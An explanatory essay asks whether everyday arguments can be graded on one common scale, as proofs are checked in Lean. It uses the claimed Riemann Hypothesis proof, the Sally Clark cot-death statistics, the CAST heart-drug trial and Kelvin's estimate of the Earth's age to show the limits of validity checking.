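# Can reasoning in ordinary language be graded on one scale, as proofs are in formal logic?

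## What formal logic certifies and what a common scale would need

An argument consists of premises (the reasons), a conclusion, and a step from the premises to the conclusion. People often grade arguments. Referees decide whether a paper's data support its claim, appeal judges decide whether a lower court's reasons support its ruling, and teachers mark essays. Formal logic studies arguments in artificial languages with exact rules, so a computer can check a formal proof line by line. The result means the same thing whether the proof concerns prime numbers or the wiring of an aircraft.

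Lawyers, doctors and most scientists argue in ordinary language rather than in formal proofs. They leave some premises unstated and reach conclusions that their evidence makes likely but does not guarantee. Logicians, probability theorists, philosophers and exam designers disagree about whether one scale could grade all this reasoning.

### Validity, soundness and strength of support

An argument has *logical validity* if its conclusion cannot be false when all its premises are true. For example, every whale is a mammal and every mammal has lungs, so every whale has lungs. A reader who has never heard of whales can confirm that this argument is valid, because it would stay valid if any other nouns, even invented ones, replaced "whale", "mammal" and "lungs".

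An argument is *sound* if it is logically valid and its premises are true. The whale argument is sound. The following one is valid but not sound: every whale is a fish; every fish has gills; so every whale has gills. It has the same form as the first, so nobody could find the fault from the form alone, without knowing some zoology.

Valid and invalid arguments can each end in a true or a false conclusion:

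| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Every whale is a mammal. Every mammal has lungs. So every whale has lungs. | Every whale is a fish. Every fish has gills. So every whale has gills. |
| **Invalid** | Every whale has lungs. Every mammal has lungs. So every whale is a mammal. | Every crocodile has lungs. Every mammal has lungs. So every crocodile is a mammal. |

The two invalid arguments share a form, and all their premises are true, but the conclusion about whales happens to be true and the one about crocodiles is false. Validity guarantees only that if an argument's premises are true, its conclusion is true too. A valid argument with false premises can still have a true conclusion (every whale is a fish; every fish has lungs; so every whale has lungs).

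Most arguments outside mathematics are meant to support their conclusions without guaranteeing them. Suppose that nineteen of the twenty guests who ate the oysters at a dinner fell ill within a day, and that none of the thirty who ate something else did. Someone concludes that the oysters made them ill. The premises could be true and the conclusion false, so the argument is invalid, but it is clearly better than the one about crocodiles. Its premises, if true, go a long way towards justifying its conclusion. This *strength of support* comes in degrees, and the argument would be weaker if only four of the twenty had fallen ill. New information could also undermine it, for instance that the oyster-eaters shared a jug of well water, so logicians call such arguments *defeasible*. The conclusion of a valid argument, by contrast, still follows whatever premises are added.

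Informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies everyday argument, keeps the two-part test but loosens both parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, a good argument has premises that are true "or epistemically acceptable in some way" and a conclusion that in some sense follows from them. The entry also quotes the philosopher David Hitchcock, who says the premises may establish a conclusion as true, likely true, plausible or acceptable. These are different grades, and his list includes no rule for converting one into another.

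### How a proof checker reaches its verdict

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and then declared themselves 99 per cent sure that it was correct, according to the technology site Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*. The figure described the referees' confidence, since the proof itself either had a gap or did not. Hales decided that only a machine could settle whether it had one, and the project to check it ran from 2003 to 2014.

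Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the human labour at about 20 work-years. He defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking because there are so many steps.

Suppose, for example, that a proof contains the lines "if P then Q" and "P", and its author then writes "Q", citing the rule called *modus ponens*. The program checks that one of the earlier lines has the form "if A then B", that the other matches A symbol for symbol, and that the new line matches B. It accepts the step if all three checks succeed and otherwise rejects the proof. The result would be the same whether P stated that a number is prime or that a tenant gave notice in March, because the program compares only symbols.

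Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians, is a more elaborate version of this. In Lean every mathematical statement is a *type*, roughly a category of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Lean checks a proof by checking that the object belongs to the type its author claims, much as a compiler rejects a program that multiplies a number by a word. A large outer program expands the author's shorthand into a minimal language, and a small inner program, the *kernel*, checks the result step by step against fixed rules. An error in the outer program does no lasting harm, because the kernel still checks its output. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can establish that a firm's books balance without knowing the business.

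This arrangement met a very large case on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. If true, it sets the tightest possible limit on the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below any given number (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines of Lean*). Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper. The proof itself was about 17 million lines of Lean.

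A day later the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, announced their "full confidence" in the proof. Their joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), goes through four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed earlier that month:

1. Is the formal statement the right one? It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
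2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not some neighbour of it? Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in other programming languages.

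On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the proof, of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. The next day Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reported that his tools had found no errors in the shorter one, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had still not decided whether to pay, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which also cites the Fields medallist James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands the proof. Rubinstein's attempt to explain it in ordinary mathematical prose ran to 265 pages and was incomplete. Mathematicians therefore had a verdict on the proof well before anyone had followed its reasoning, which shows that reaching such a verdict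 doesn't require understanding the subject.

### What the check leaves open

The kernel checks that a proof proves its formal statement. It cannot check that this statement is the one mathematicians meant, because what they meant exists only in ordinary mathematical language. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard writes out what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts the code as a well-formed statement, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, which makes a = b = c = 0 a counterexample.

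That slip would be noticed, because no proof of a false statement should pass. A slip in the other direction is more dangerous. If a typing error required a, b and c to be greater than zero and less than one, no whole numbers would meet the condition. The statement would then be true only because it covered no cases, and a trivial proof of it would get the same verdict as a real proof of Fermat's theorem.

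The Riemann Hypothesis was a favourable case in this respect. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of it the year before anyone had a proof to check against it, and Mathlib's version takes up one line. By contrast, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, for which the company Axiom announced a verified proof in 2026, rests on definitions that fill about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He also looked at the 290 mathematical results that the AI company OpenAI had released with Lean code attached. In around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though he adds that OpenAI never claimed it did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the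 headline theorem in the code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

Public quarrels over such results tend to be about this gap. When OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, a part of another million-dollar problem, the physics blogger Peter Woit replied in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem expressly rules out. Woit is a hostile source, but his complaint does not depend on an error in the proof. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow has led to a similar dispute. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* calls that proof logically impeccable but reports that mathematicians dispute whether it answers the original question. People can only settle such disputes by arguing in ordinary language about what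 a sentence means. The risk of mistranslation is far greater in legal and medical arguments, because they have no vetted library of definitions.

The checker may also be faulty. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, which exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The developers say they pushed a fix within an hour of the formal report, in an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. ("Soundness" here means that the checker accepts no false proof.) Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with con-leche, a kernel that has been proved consistent if set theory is. He still calls it "not bulletproof", because the compiler that builds it may have bugs, so his colleagues also produced a version in a second programming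 language. He thinks the same bug is very unlikely to occur in both.

The reason to believe that the Riemann proof passed legitimately is that many people, machines and kernels reached the same result. As in the oyster argument, these premises support the conclusion very strongly but do not guarantee it. Even here, then, our confidence in a valid argument depends on one that is strong but invalid.

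### What follows and what to believe

Even if the kernel works and the formal statement is the right one, the certificate covers only the link between premises and conclusion. In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman distinguished *implication*, a relation between statements, from *inference*, a reasoned change in what a person believes. Logic is a theory of implication, of what follows from what, and Harman denied that it is also a theory of what to believe.

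Suppose a man believes that whales are fish and that all fish have gills. A friend points out that these beliefs imply that whales have gills. The man has watched whales come up to breathe and is quite sure they have no gills. The argument is valid, but he should give up a premise rather than accept its conclusion. Its validity means only that he cannot consistently believe both premises and deny the conclusion. To decide which of the three to give up, he needs to know about whales. Harman had a second reason for distinguishing implication from inference. Anyone's beliefs imply endless trivialities, and nobody has reason to believe them all. For example, "snow is white" implies "snow is white or the moon is a cheese", and any other claim could replace the one about the moon.

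Some philosophers think that Harman cut the tie too cleanly. Hartry Field has proposed that valid arguments constrain degrees of confidence even where they do not dictate beliefs. If premises A₁ to Aₙ plainly imply B, then a reasonable person's confidence in B should be at least

P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) − (n − 1).

With two premises at 0.95 each, confidence in the conclusion must be at least 0.9. With ten such premises, the minimum falls to 0.5. The proposal therefore lets logic constrain belief, but the constraint weakens quickly as premises are added. A long argument can be valid at every step and start from premises that each look safe, yet have a conclusion that is as likely to be false as true.

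This is why the certificate is so valuable in mathematics. According to Xataka, the Riemann proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Very few mathematicians would reject one of those axioms to avoid accepting a theorem. In a courtroom or a debate over drug policy, the two sides usually disagree about the premises, so a certificate of validity would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

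### Four requirements for a common scale

Logical validity has no degrees. A proof with one bad step in 17 million lines fails the check, as does a proof with a thousand bad steps. Marks out of ten for arguments must therefore measure something other than validity, which might be strength of support, the credibility of the premises, or some blend of the two. Whatever it measures, a *common scale* is a grading on which the same mark means the same quality of reasoning in every field. A *field* is a domain of argument, such as law or medicine, with its own kinds of evidence. A common scale would have to meet four requirements.

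Two graders, whether people or AI models, must give the same argument much the same mark when they work independently. Lean meets this requirement about as well as anything could, since dozens of people ran the Riemann proof on their own machines and none reported a different answer. But agreement isn't enough, because a scale that awarded one point per hundred words would produce perfect agreement without measuring the quality of the reasoning.

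Arguments with higher marks must also have correct conclusions more often than arguments with lower marks. The argument about the oysters deserves a good mark even if the well water turns out to be the cause, and the invalid argument that whales are mammals deserves a poor one even though its conclusion is true. Because a single case proves little, testing this requirement takes many arguments and a way to check their conclusions without relying on the arguments themselves.

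The marks also must not simply measure *persuasiveness*, meaning how far an argument changes its audience's beliefs, whether or not it is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces two separate traditions back to antiquity: logic, which treats an argument as an attempt to justify a conclusion, and rhetoric, which treats it as an attempt to win over an audience. Unlike a kernel, a human grader is always part of the audience, so a well-told argument may earn its mark by persuading the grader. High agreement among graders doesn't rule this out, because the same unsound argument can persuade a whole panel.

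Finally, a mark must mean the same thing in every field. Formal logic meets this requirement automatically, because *modus ponens* is the same rule whether the argument is about primes or tenants, but graded marks do not. Experienced law examiners might agree closely with one another, as might experienced clinicians, and both groups might give their highest marks to arguments that prove correct. A seven in law could still stand for weaker support than a seven in medicine, because each group may have learned to mark an argument against the others it usually sees. Testing for this would require giving legal and medical arguments to the same graders, or tying both sets of marks to some outside quantity, such as how often the conclusions at each mark turn out to be true.

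## Three convincing arguments that reached wrong conclusions

In 1999 a jury in Chester heard an argument about the rarity of cot deaths. A decade earlier, doctors were prescribing heart drugs because of an argument about irregular heartbeats, and a century before that, physicists thought they had calculated the age of the Earth. All three arguments came from respected experts and led to wrong conclusions, but the faults were in different parts of the arguments, and a critic would have needed different knowledge to find each one.

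### The trial of Sally Clark

Sally Clark was a solicitor in Cheshire. Her first son, Christopher, died suddenly in December 1996 at 11 weeks, and her second, Harry, died in January 1998 at 8 weeks. The pathologist, Alan Williams, had attributed Christopher's death to a lung infection but changed his mind after examining Harry, and the Crown charged Clark with murdering both. Most of the trial evidence was medical, and the doctors disagreed about it. The jury also heard a statistic that became the best-known part of the case. *Clark, R v* (Kay, 2003), the Court of Appeal judgment explaining why the court quashed her convictions, quotes the testimony at length.

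The number came from Roy Meadow, a professor of paediatrics. He drew on a large government-funded study of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death), the sudden, unexplained death of a baby. The study grouped families by three risk factors, which were the mother's age, a smoker in the household, and the lack of a wage earner. For families with none of these, such as the Clarks, it put the chance of a cot death at 1 in 8,543. Meadow multiplied this figure by itself and got about 1 in 73 million. He added that, with some 700,000 births a year in Britain, two such deaths would occur in one family by chance about once a century. He compared the odds to those of winning with an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National four years running.

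Nobody in court set out a complete argument from this figure to a verdict, but the obvious one is this:

1. In a family like the Clarks', the chance that a baby will die of cot death is 1 in 8,543.
2. One cot death in a family does not make another more likely. (Nobody stated this premise.)
3. So the chance of two cot deaths in such a family is 1 in 8,543 × 8,543, or about 1 in 73 million.
4. Two babies in this family died suddenly.
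5. So the chance that both died naturally, and that their mother is innocent, is about 1 in 73 million.

This argument contains two errors, one of which is premise 2. Multiplying the chances of two events gives the chance of both only if the events are *independent*, meaning that one doesn't change the chance of the other. Horse races in different years are roughly independent, so when Meadow compared the deaths to the Grand National, he assumed what he needed to show, that the deaths were independent too. But two babies with the same parents share genes and a home. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that nobody had produced data to justify the assumption, and that unknown genetic or environmental factors might well make a cot death much more likely in a family that had already had one.

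The size of the error depends on how much more likely a cot death is after a first one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a second death were 1 in 200. The chance of two would then be about 1 in 1.7 million, more than forty times Meadow's figure. The study's text included a warning that its figures did not account for other factors that might run in families, but the jurors saw only the table. The appeal judges also noticed that Clark had received counselling and advice under a programme for parents who had already lost a baby to cot death. Such a programme would be a waste of effort if a second death were as unlikely as Meadow's figure implied.

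The other error is the step to line 5, which would fail even if 1 in 73 million were exactly right. Line 3 gives the probability of two deaths if only cot death is at work. Line 5 gives the probability that only cot death was at work, now that two babies have died. In symbols, with the upright bar read as "given", the argument confuses

P(two deaths | natural causes) with P(natural causes | two deaths).

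*Conviction by mathematical error?* (Watkins, 2000), an editorial in the *BMJ*, gives an example of what lawyers and statisticians call the *prosecutor's fallacy*, from a case that included DNA evidence. The court heard that the odds against a chance match were 20 million to one, which seems to make guilt almost certain. But the United Kingdom had about 60 million people, so about three of them would be expected to match, the defendant and two strangers. On the DNA alone, the chance that the defendant was innocent would have been about two in three, though the other evidence in that case was overwhelming.

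The same reasoning applies to rare deaths. Very few mothers lose two babies to cot death, but very few murder two babies either, and the jury already knew that something very rare had happened. The Royal Statistical Society said that the deaths' likelihood under one explanation has to be compared with their likelihood under the other, which statisticians do with likelihood ratios.

Even the choice between cot death and murder left out death from an identifiable illness. Williams had sent samples from Harry's body to a laboratory, which found the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* at several sites, including the normally sterile fluid around the brain and spine. He told neither the prosecution nor the defence. The results were found in hospital records after Clark had lost her first appeal. A consultant pathologist, Professor Morris, concluded from them that an overwhelming infection was the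 most likely cause of death, though other doctors disagreed.

The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in January 2003, mainly because of the undisclosed tests. The judges heard only brief argument about the statistics, but they said the figure would in all probability have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal. They thought the medical evidence was too divided for a jury to be sure of murder, but they did not find that Clark was innocent, so the case refutes only the near-certainty in line 5.

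It is harder to say how many people found the number convincing. The jury convicted by ten votes to two, after the trial judge warned them that "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics". Kay suspects that the racing comparison had a major effect despite the warning, but accepts that nobody will ever know. The jurors also had other evidence, including seven similarities the Crown listed between the deaths, such as the babies' ages and the time of evening. The appeal judges later thought that only two of the seven, the alleged signs of earlier abuse and of recent injury, could point to guilt.

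The judges at Clark's first appeal, in October 2000, recognised the prosecutor's fallacy. They agreed that the figure didn't help decide whether the deaths were natural, although they absolved Meadow of misusing it. The multiplication troubled them less, because they thought the Crown was only making the broad point that repeated cot deaths are very unusual, and the precise figure did not matter. The Royal Statistical Society rejected that defence a year later. It said the error was probably very large and always in the direction that hurt the defendant, so the figure was unusable even as a rough estimate. The judges had upheld the convictions anyway because they thought the rest of the case was overwhelming, but they did not know about the bacteria.

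### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start too early, in the heart's lower chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, begin by noting that these beats are a risk factor for death after a heart attack and that doctors often treated them with drugs. The case for doing so was simple:

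1. Heart-attack survivors who have these extra beats are more likely to die than those who do not.
2. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats.
3. Treatments that remove a risk factor generally reduce the risk. (Usually left unstated.)
4. So giving these drugs to survivors with extra beats will probably save lives.

Premise 3 is what philosophers call a *warrant*, a general rule that justifies the step from the evidence to the claim. This one has often held. High blood pressure, for example, is a risk factor for strokes, and drugs that lower it prevent strokes. But the rule can fail if the risk factor is a symptom of underlying damage that the treatment leaves untouched, or if the drug does harm of its own.

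The doctors had evidence for premises 1 and 2 but very little for line 4. Researchers had studied whether suppressing the beats improved survival in the 1970s and 1980s, but according to Wiki Journal Club their studies were too small to be conclusive. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute then ran a pilot study, and the results were encouraging enough that it funded a full-scale one, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

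Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 hospitals and clinics, with a plan for 4,400 patients, according to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, Veeva's copy of the trial's registry record. Every patient first took one of the drugs openly, so that doctors could see whether it suppressed the extra beats. Only patients who responded entered the main part of the trial, which randomly assigned them to continue the drug or take a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which they had.

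The first stage matters for finding the fault in the argument. The trial admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so premise 2 was true of everyone in it. If the treated patients did no better than the others, a failure to suppress extra beats could not be the reason.

In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the results so far. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. In the final count, which covered slightly more patients, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on the placebo had died after an average of ten months (Journal Watch, 1991). These death rates, 8.3 and 3.5 per cent, mean the drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were meant to control, killed 43 of the treated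 patients and 16 of those on the placebo.

The investigators could not explain the extra deaths, and at first these two drugs alone might have been to blame. The trial went on testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, according to Veeva. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or received no treatment.

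Premises 1 and 2 were still true, since the extra beats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them. Premise 3 also still holds as a general rule about treatments. The trial revealed an exception to it, just as learning of a shared jug of well water might overturn the argument about the oysters.

A careful doctor in 1987 could have identified premise 3 as the weak spot, and the institute's willingness to give some patients a placebo suggests that its advisers did not consider the question settled. But thinking about the argument could not have revealed that the drugs more than doubled the death rate. That required counting deaths, so it would be unfair to mark the argument down for its conclusion. On the evidence of 1987, it gave a good reason to expect a benefit and a better reason to run a trial. The doctors who had already made the drugs a routine treatment trusted the argument more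 than it deserved.

### Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age

Rock gets hotter with depth, so heat must be flowing out of the Earth. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, who later became Lord Kelvin, used this fact to estimate how long ago the planet's molten surface had turned solid. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) explains the idea with a hot turkey in a freezer. After five minutes only the outer centimetre has cooled, and the temperature rises by 20 degrees for each millimetre below the skin. After twenty minutes the outer two centimetres have cooled, and the rise is only 10 degrees per millimetre. Someone who measures this rise can therefore work out when the turkey went into the freezer.

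Thomson, in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, applied the French mathematician Joseph Fourier's theory of heat conduction to the planet. If a solid starts at one temperature throughout and its surface suddenly becomes V degrees cooler and stays that way, then after a time t the temperature just below the surface rises with depth at the rate

G = V / √(πκt).

The symbol κ stands for how readily heat spreads through the rock. When the time quadruples, G halves, as it does in the turkey. Solving for the time gives

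t = V² / (πκG²).

Thomson took V to be 7,000 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature that scientists then generally assumed for melting rock. He took κ to be 400 square feet a year, based on measurements near Edinburgh, and G to be one degree for every 50 feet of depth, the accepted rough average. These figures give an age of about 98 million years. A melting temperature of 10,000 degrees, which he considered extremely high, gives 200 million.

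He knew that the measurements were poor and that nobody had studied how rock conducts heat when it is very hot. He therefore allowed wide limits and concluded that the Earth had probably solidified between 20 million and 400 million years ago. (American Scientist gives the lower limit as 24 million, but the paper of 1862 has 20 million.) His argument was roughly this:

1. The Earth was once as hot as melting rock throughout, or at least to a great depth.
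2. Since it solidified, heat has moved through it only by conduction, and the rock at depth conducts heat much as rock at the surface does.
3. Nothing inside the Earth produces new heat.
4. Near the surface, the temperature now rises by about one degree Fahrenheit for every 50 feet of depth.
5. So the Earth solidified between 20 million and 400 million years ago.

The mathematics is correct, and Thomson gave reasons for his premises. He considered whether slow chemical reactions underground might supply the heat, and judged it extremely improbable that they were going on everywhere at great depth. He also argued that the planet must be solid. Experiments indicated that molten rock shrinks by about a fifth when it freezes, so an early crust would have been denser than the liquid below and would have broken up and sunk. In separate work he had concluded that the Earth as a whole is more rigid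 than a globe of glass.

A second calculation seemed to confirm the first. Thomson estimated how long the Sun could have shone if its energy came from the gravitational collapse that formed it, and got no more than 100 million years. The two methods gave similar ages, which scientists rightly take as a reason for confidence, but both ages were wrong, for different reasons. The Sun gets its energy from nuclear fusion, which nobody knew about then, while the main error about the Earth did not involve an unknown source of energy.

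Many geologists wanted far more time than this but were poorly equipped to dispute the physics. Kelvin recalled asking the Scottish geologist Andrew Ramsay in 1867 whether geological history could have lasted ten billion years. Ramsay said it could, and added that he could no more judge the physicists' reasons for limiting geological time than Kelvin could judge the geologists' reasons for extending it. Kelvin replied that Ramsay could understand the physics perfectly well if he gave his mind to it. According to American Scientist, nobody examined the physics in this way until 1895.

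John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, challenged premise 2. After failing to persuade Kelvin in private, he published his objection in *Nature* in January 1895, writing that it was hopeless to look for an error in Kelvin's calculation. In Kelvin's model, conduction is so slow that after 100 million years only the outer 100 kilometres or so have lost much heat. As this cooled layer thickens, G falls, so a much older Earth would have a much lower G than people measured. Perry asked what would happen if heat moved more easily deep down than near the surface, for instance because the interior was fluid enough to circulate. Currents would then keep bringing heat from the whole interior to the bottom of a thin solid lid, so the lid would not thicken and G would stay high. Perry found that with a lid 50 kilometres thick, the measurements fitted any age up to two or three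 billion years.

In *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin replied that Perry had relied heavily on the idea that rock conducts heat better as it gets hotter, by 75 per cent for every 100 degrees Celsius. In unpublished experiments on five kinds of rock in 1885 and 1886, Robert Weber had found practically no change in the conductivity of basalt and marble, and a fall of between 19 and 44 per cent in the other three. These results seriously weakened the version of Perry's objection that relied on conductivity rising with temperature, but they didn't affect the version in which the interior circulates, because currents carry heat however poorly the rock conducts it.

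In the same reply Kelvin revised his estimate, because experiments now showed that basalt melts at a far lower temperature than he had assumed in 1862. Because t depends on the square of V, this correction alone would have cut his figure of 100 million years to about 10 million. After allowing for the way pressure raises the melting point, he came close to the 24 million years that the American geologist Clarence King had calculated in 1893, so better data had moved his estimate further from the truth. Even with today's best values for all three quantities, Kelvin's formula gives only 24 to 96 million years, according to American Scientist.

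Perry's objection was public knowledge. *Geological Time*, an item in New Zealand's *Tuapeka Times* in July 1895, said that a better-conducting interior might make the Earth enormously older than earlier calculations allowed. But Kelvin's reply seems to have prevailed among specialists. *On the Age of the World*, a geological article from the same year, says the evidence almost certainly did not support Perry's hypothesis about conductivity, and that geologists would now have even less time for the events they studied. *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* (England, Molnar and Richter, 2007) notes that Kelvin held to an estimate far below the geologists' for more than fifty years.

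The US Geological Survey puts the Earth's age at 4.54 billion years. This figure comes from the radioactive decay of uranium into lead, and measures the time since these elements became part of the solid bodies of the Solar System. It is more than eleven times Kelvin's 1862 upper limit and nearly 190 times his 1895 estimate.

Premise 3 was false because radioactivity, which Kelvin did not know about, produces heat inside the Earth. Many people believe this explains his error, but correcting the premise would barely have changed his answer. Radioactive heat arises throughout the mantle, the layer of rock 2,900 kilometres thick beneath the crust. In Kelvin's model, only heat from the outer 100 kilometres, about 5 per cent of the mantle's volume, would have had time to reach the surface. A critic who stopped after finding this false premise would have missed the main cause of Kelvin's error.

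### What a check of logical form would have found

If someone had translated all three arguments into a formal language and run them through a proof checker, Kelvin's would have passed, because his conclusion follows from his premises once the measurement uncertainties are included. The multiplication in the Clark case would also have passed, since premises 1 and 2 imply line 3. The assumption that cot deaths are independent is a small-scale false model, and a proof checker cannot test whether babies in one family share a risk.

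The step to line 5 in the Clark argument, by contrast, can be shown to be invalid without any medical knowledge. The DNA example proves it, because it has the same form, and there the match is very improbable if the defendant is innocent, but on the DNA alone his innocence is quite likely. A checker would catch the mistake only if the translator didn't add a premise to justify the step. Someone who believed the fallacy might add one, such as "if the evidence is very improbable given innocence, then innocence is equally improbable given the evidence". The argument would then be valid but have one more false premise.

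The checker's verdict on the heart drug argument would depend on one word in premise 3, not on the deaths in the trial. If the premise is that removing a risk factor *always* reduces the risk, the argument is valid and the checker accepts it. If the word is *generally*, the premises don't guarantee that the drugs will save lives, and the checker rejects it. It would have rejected that version in 1987 for the same reason, along with the argument about the oysters and most of the good arguments in medicine.

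| Faulty step | Defect | Verdict of a proof checker | What a critic needed to find the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark: from rare deaths to improbable innocence | Fallacious inference | Fails, unless the fallacy is added as a premise | An understanding of probability |
| Clark: squaring 1 in 8,543 | False model | Passes | Knowledge of how cot deaths cluster in families |
| Heart drugs: from fewer extra beats to fewer deaths | Defeated generalisation | Depends on "always" or "generally" | A trial that counted deaths |
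| Kelvin: cooling by conduction alone | False model | Passes | Knowledge of how heat moves inside the Earth |

These differences make it hard to give each argument one mark. The heart-drug argument deserves a better mark than the inference from rare deaths to guilt, although both conclusions were wrong, because only the second argument was bad given the information available at the time. Kelvin's argument would get the highest mark if graders judged only the reasoning from premises to conclusion. To mark it down for its premises in 1862, they would have needed to spot the flaw that Perry identified in 1895. Even then, most of the experts who could read his objection sided with Kelvin.

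## The view that arguments should be translated into formal logic

The argument for treating heart-attack survivors with encainide is valid if its premise is that removing a risk factor always reduces the risk, and invalid if the premise is that it generally does. Some philosophers still think validity is the right test, and take this as a sign that the argument was incomplete. They think every good argument is logically valid once its hidden premises are stated, a view known as *deductivism*. If they are right, the same test works for arguments in law, medicine and mathematics.

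Gottfried Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher and mathematician, held the most ambitious version of this view. He wanted a symbolic language in which every simple concept had its own sign, so that reasoning would become a kind of arithmetic. Two philosophers who disagreed could then say "let us calculate". The plan needed exact rules of inference and a complete analysis of human concepts. Logicians have developed such rules since the late nineteenth century, but nobody has produced the analysis.

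### The case for writing out hidden premises

Modern deductivists ask for less than Leibniz did. The Canadian philosopher Leo Groarke defends a view he calls natural-language deductivism, which leaves arguments in ordinary words and treats them as attempts at valid ones. If a step doesn't follow, the analyst looks for the premise the speaker took for granted.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from November 2001, when the US Vice-President, Dick Cheney, explained why foreigners accused of terrorism would not be treated as prisoners of war. He said that someone who enters the United States illegally is not a lawful combatant, and so doesn't deserve that treatment. The conclusion doesn't follow from what he said, but it does if we add the premise that only lawful combatants deserve to be treated as prisoners of war. Once this premise is stated, a critic can ask an international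 lawyer whether it is true.

Deductivists can handle uncertain arguments in the same way. To conclude that the oysters made the dinner guests ill, we can add the premise that if nearly everyone who ate a dish fell ill and nobody else did, the dish made them ill. The argument is now valid, and doubt about the inference has become doubt about the new premise. Anyone who learns about the shared jug of well water has a reason to reject that premise. By Hartry Field's rule, someone with confidence 0.95 in the report of the illnesses and 0.9 in the added premise should have confidence of at least 0.85 in the conclusion.

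The best reason to work this way is that unstated premises often escape criticism. At Sally Clark's trial, nobody stated the premise that one cot death in a family leaves the chance of another unchanged. If the prosecution had had to write it down before multiplying the probabilities, the defence could have asked for the data behind it. Deductivists accept that a valid argument can have a false premise, as Kelvin's did, so they don't claim that a validity test would have shown the prosecution's premise to be false. They say that people who know the subject must find the false premise.

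### From words to a solver's verdict

Translating an argument into logic used to require a trained logician. A language model can now write the first draft, and an *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver* can check the result. The solver takes a set of formulas and looks for a situation in which they are all true. Leonardo de Moura, who later created Lean, wrote one of the best-known solvers, Z3, with Nikolaj Bjørner.

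Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, work through a problem about computer monitors. Leaving out two premises that play no part, it runs as follows:

| In words | In first-order logic |
|---|---|
| All monitors in the lab are cheaper than their original prices. | ∀x (LabMonitor(x) → Discounted(x)) |
| A monitor that is cheaper than its original price has a resolution of 1080p. | ∀x (Discounted(x) → Res1080p(x)) |
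| LG34 is in the lab. | LabMonitor(LG34) |
| So LG34 has a resolution of 1080p. | Res1080p(LG34) |

The symbol ∀x means "for every x", and the arrow means "if … then". To test the argument, the solver adds the denial of the conclusion, ¬Res1080p(LG34), to the three premises and searches for a situation in which all four formulas are true. The first premise, applied to LG34, implies that LG34 is discounted, and the second then implies that its resolution is 1080p. This contradicts ¬Res1080p(LG34), so no such situation exists. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means that the conclusion follows.

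Without the third premise, the solver would find a situation that fits, such as one where LG34 is in a shop, at full price, with a different resolution. The solver would then return "satisfiable", and the argument would fail.

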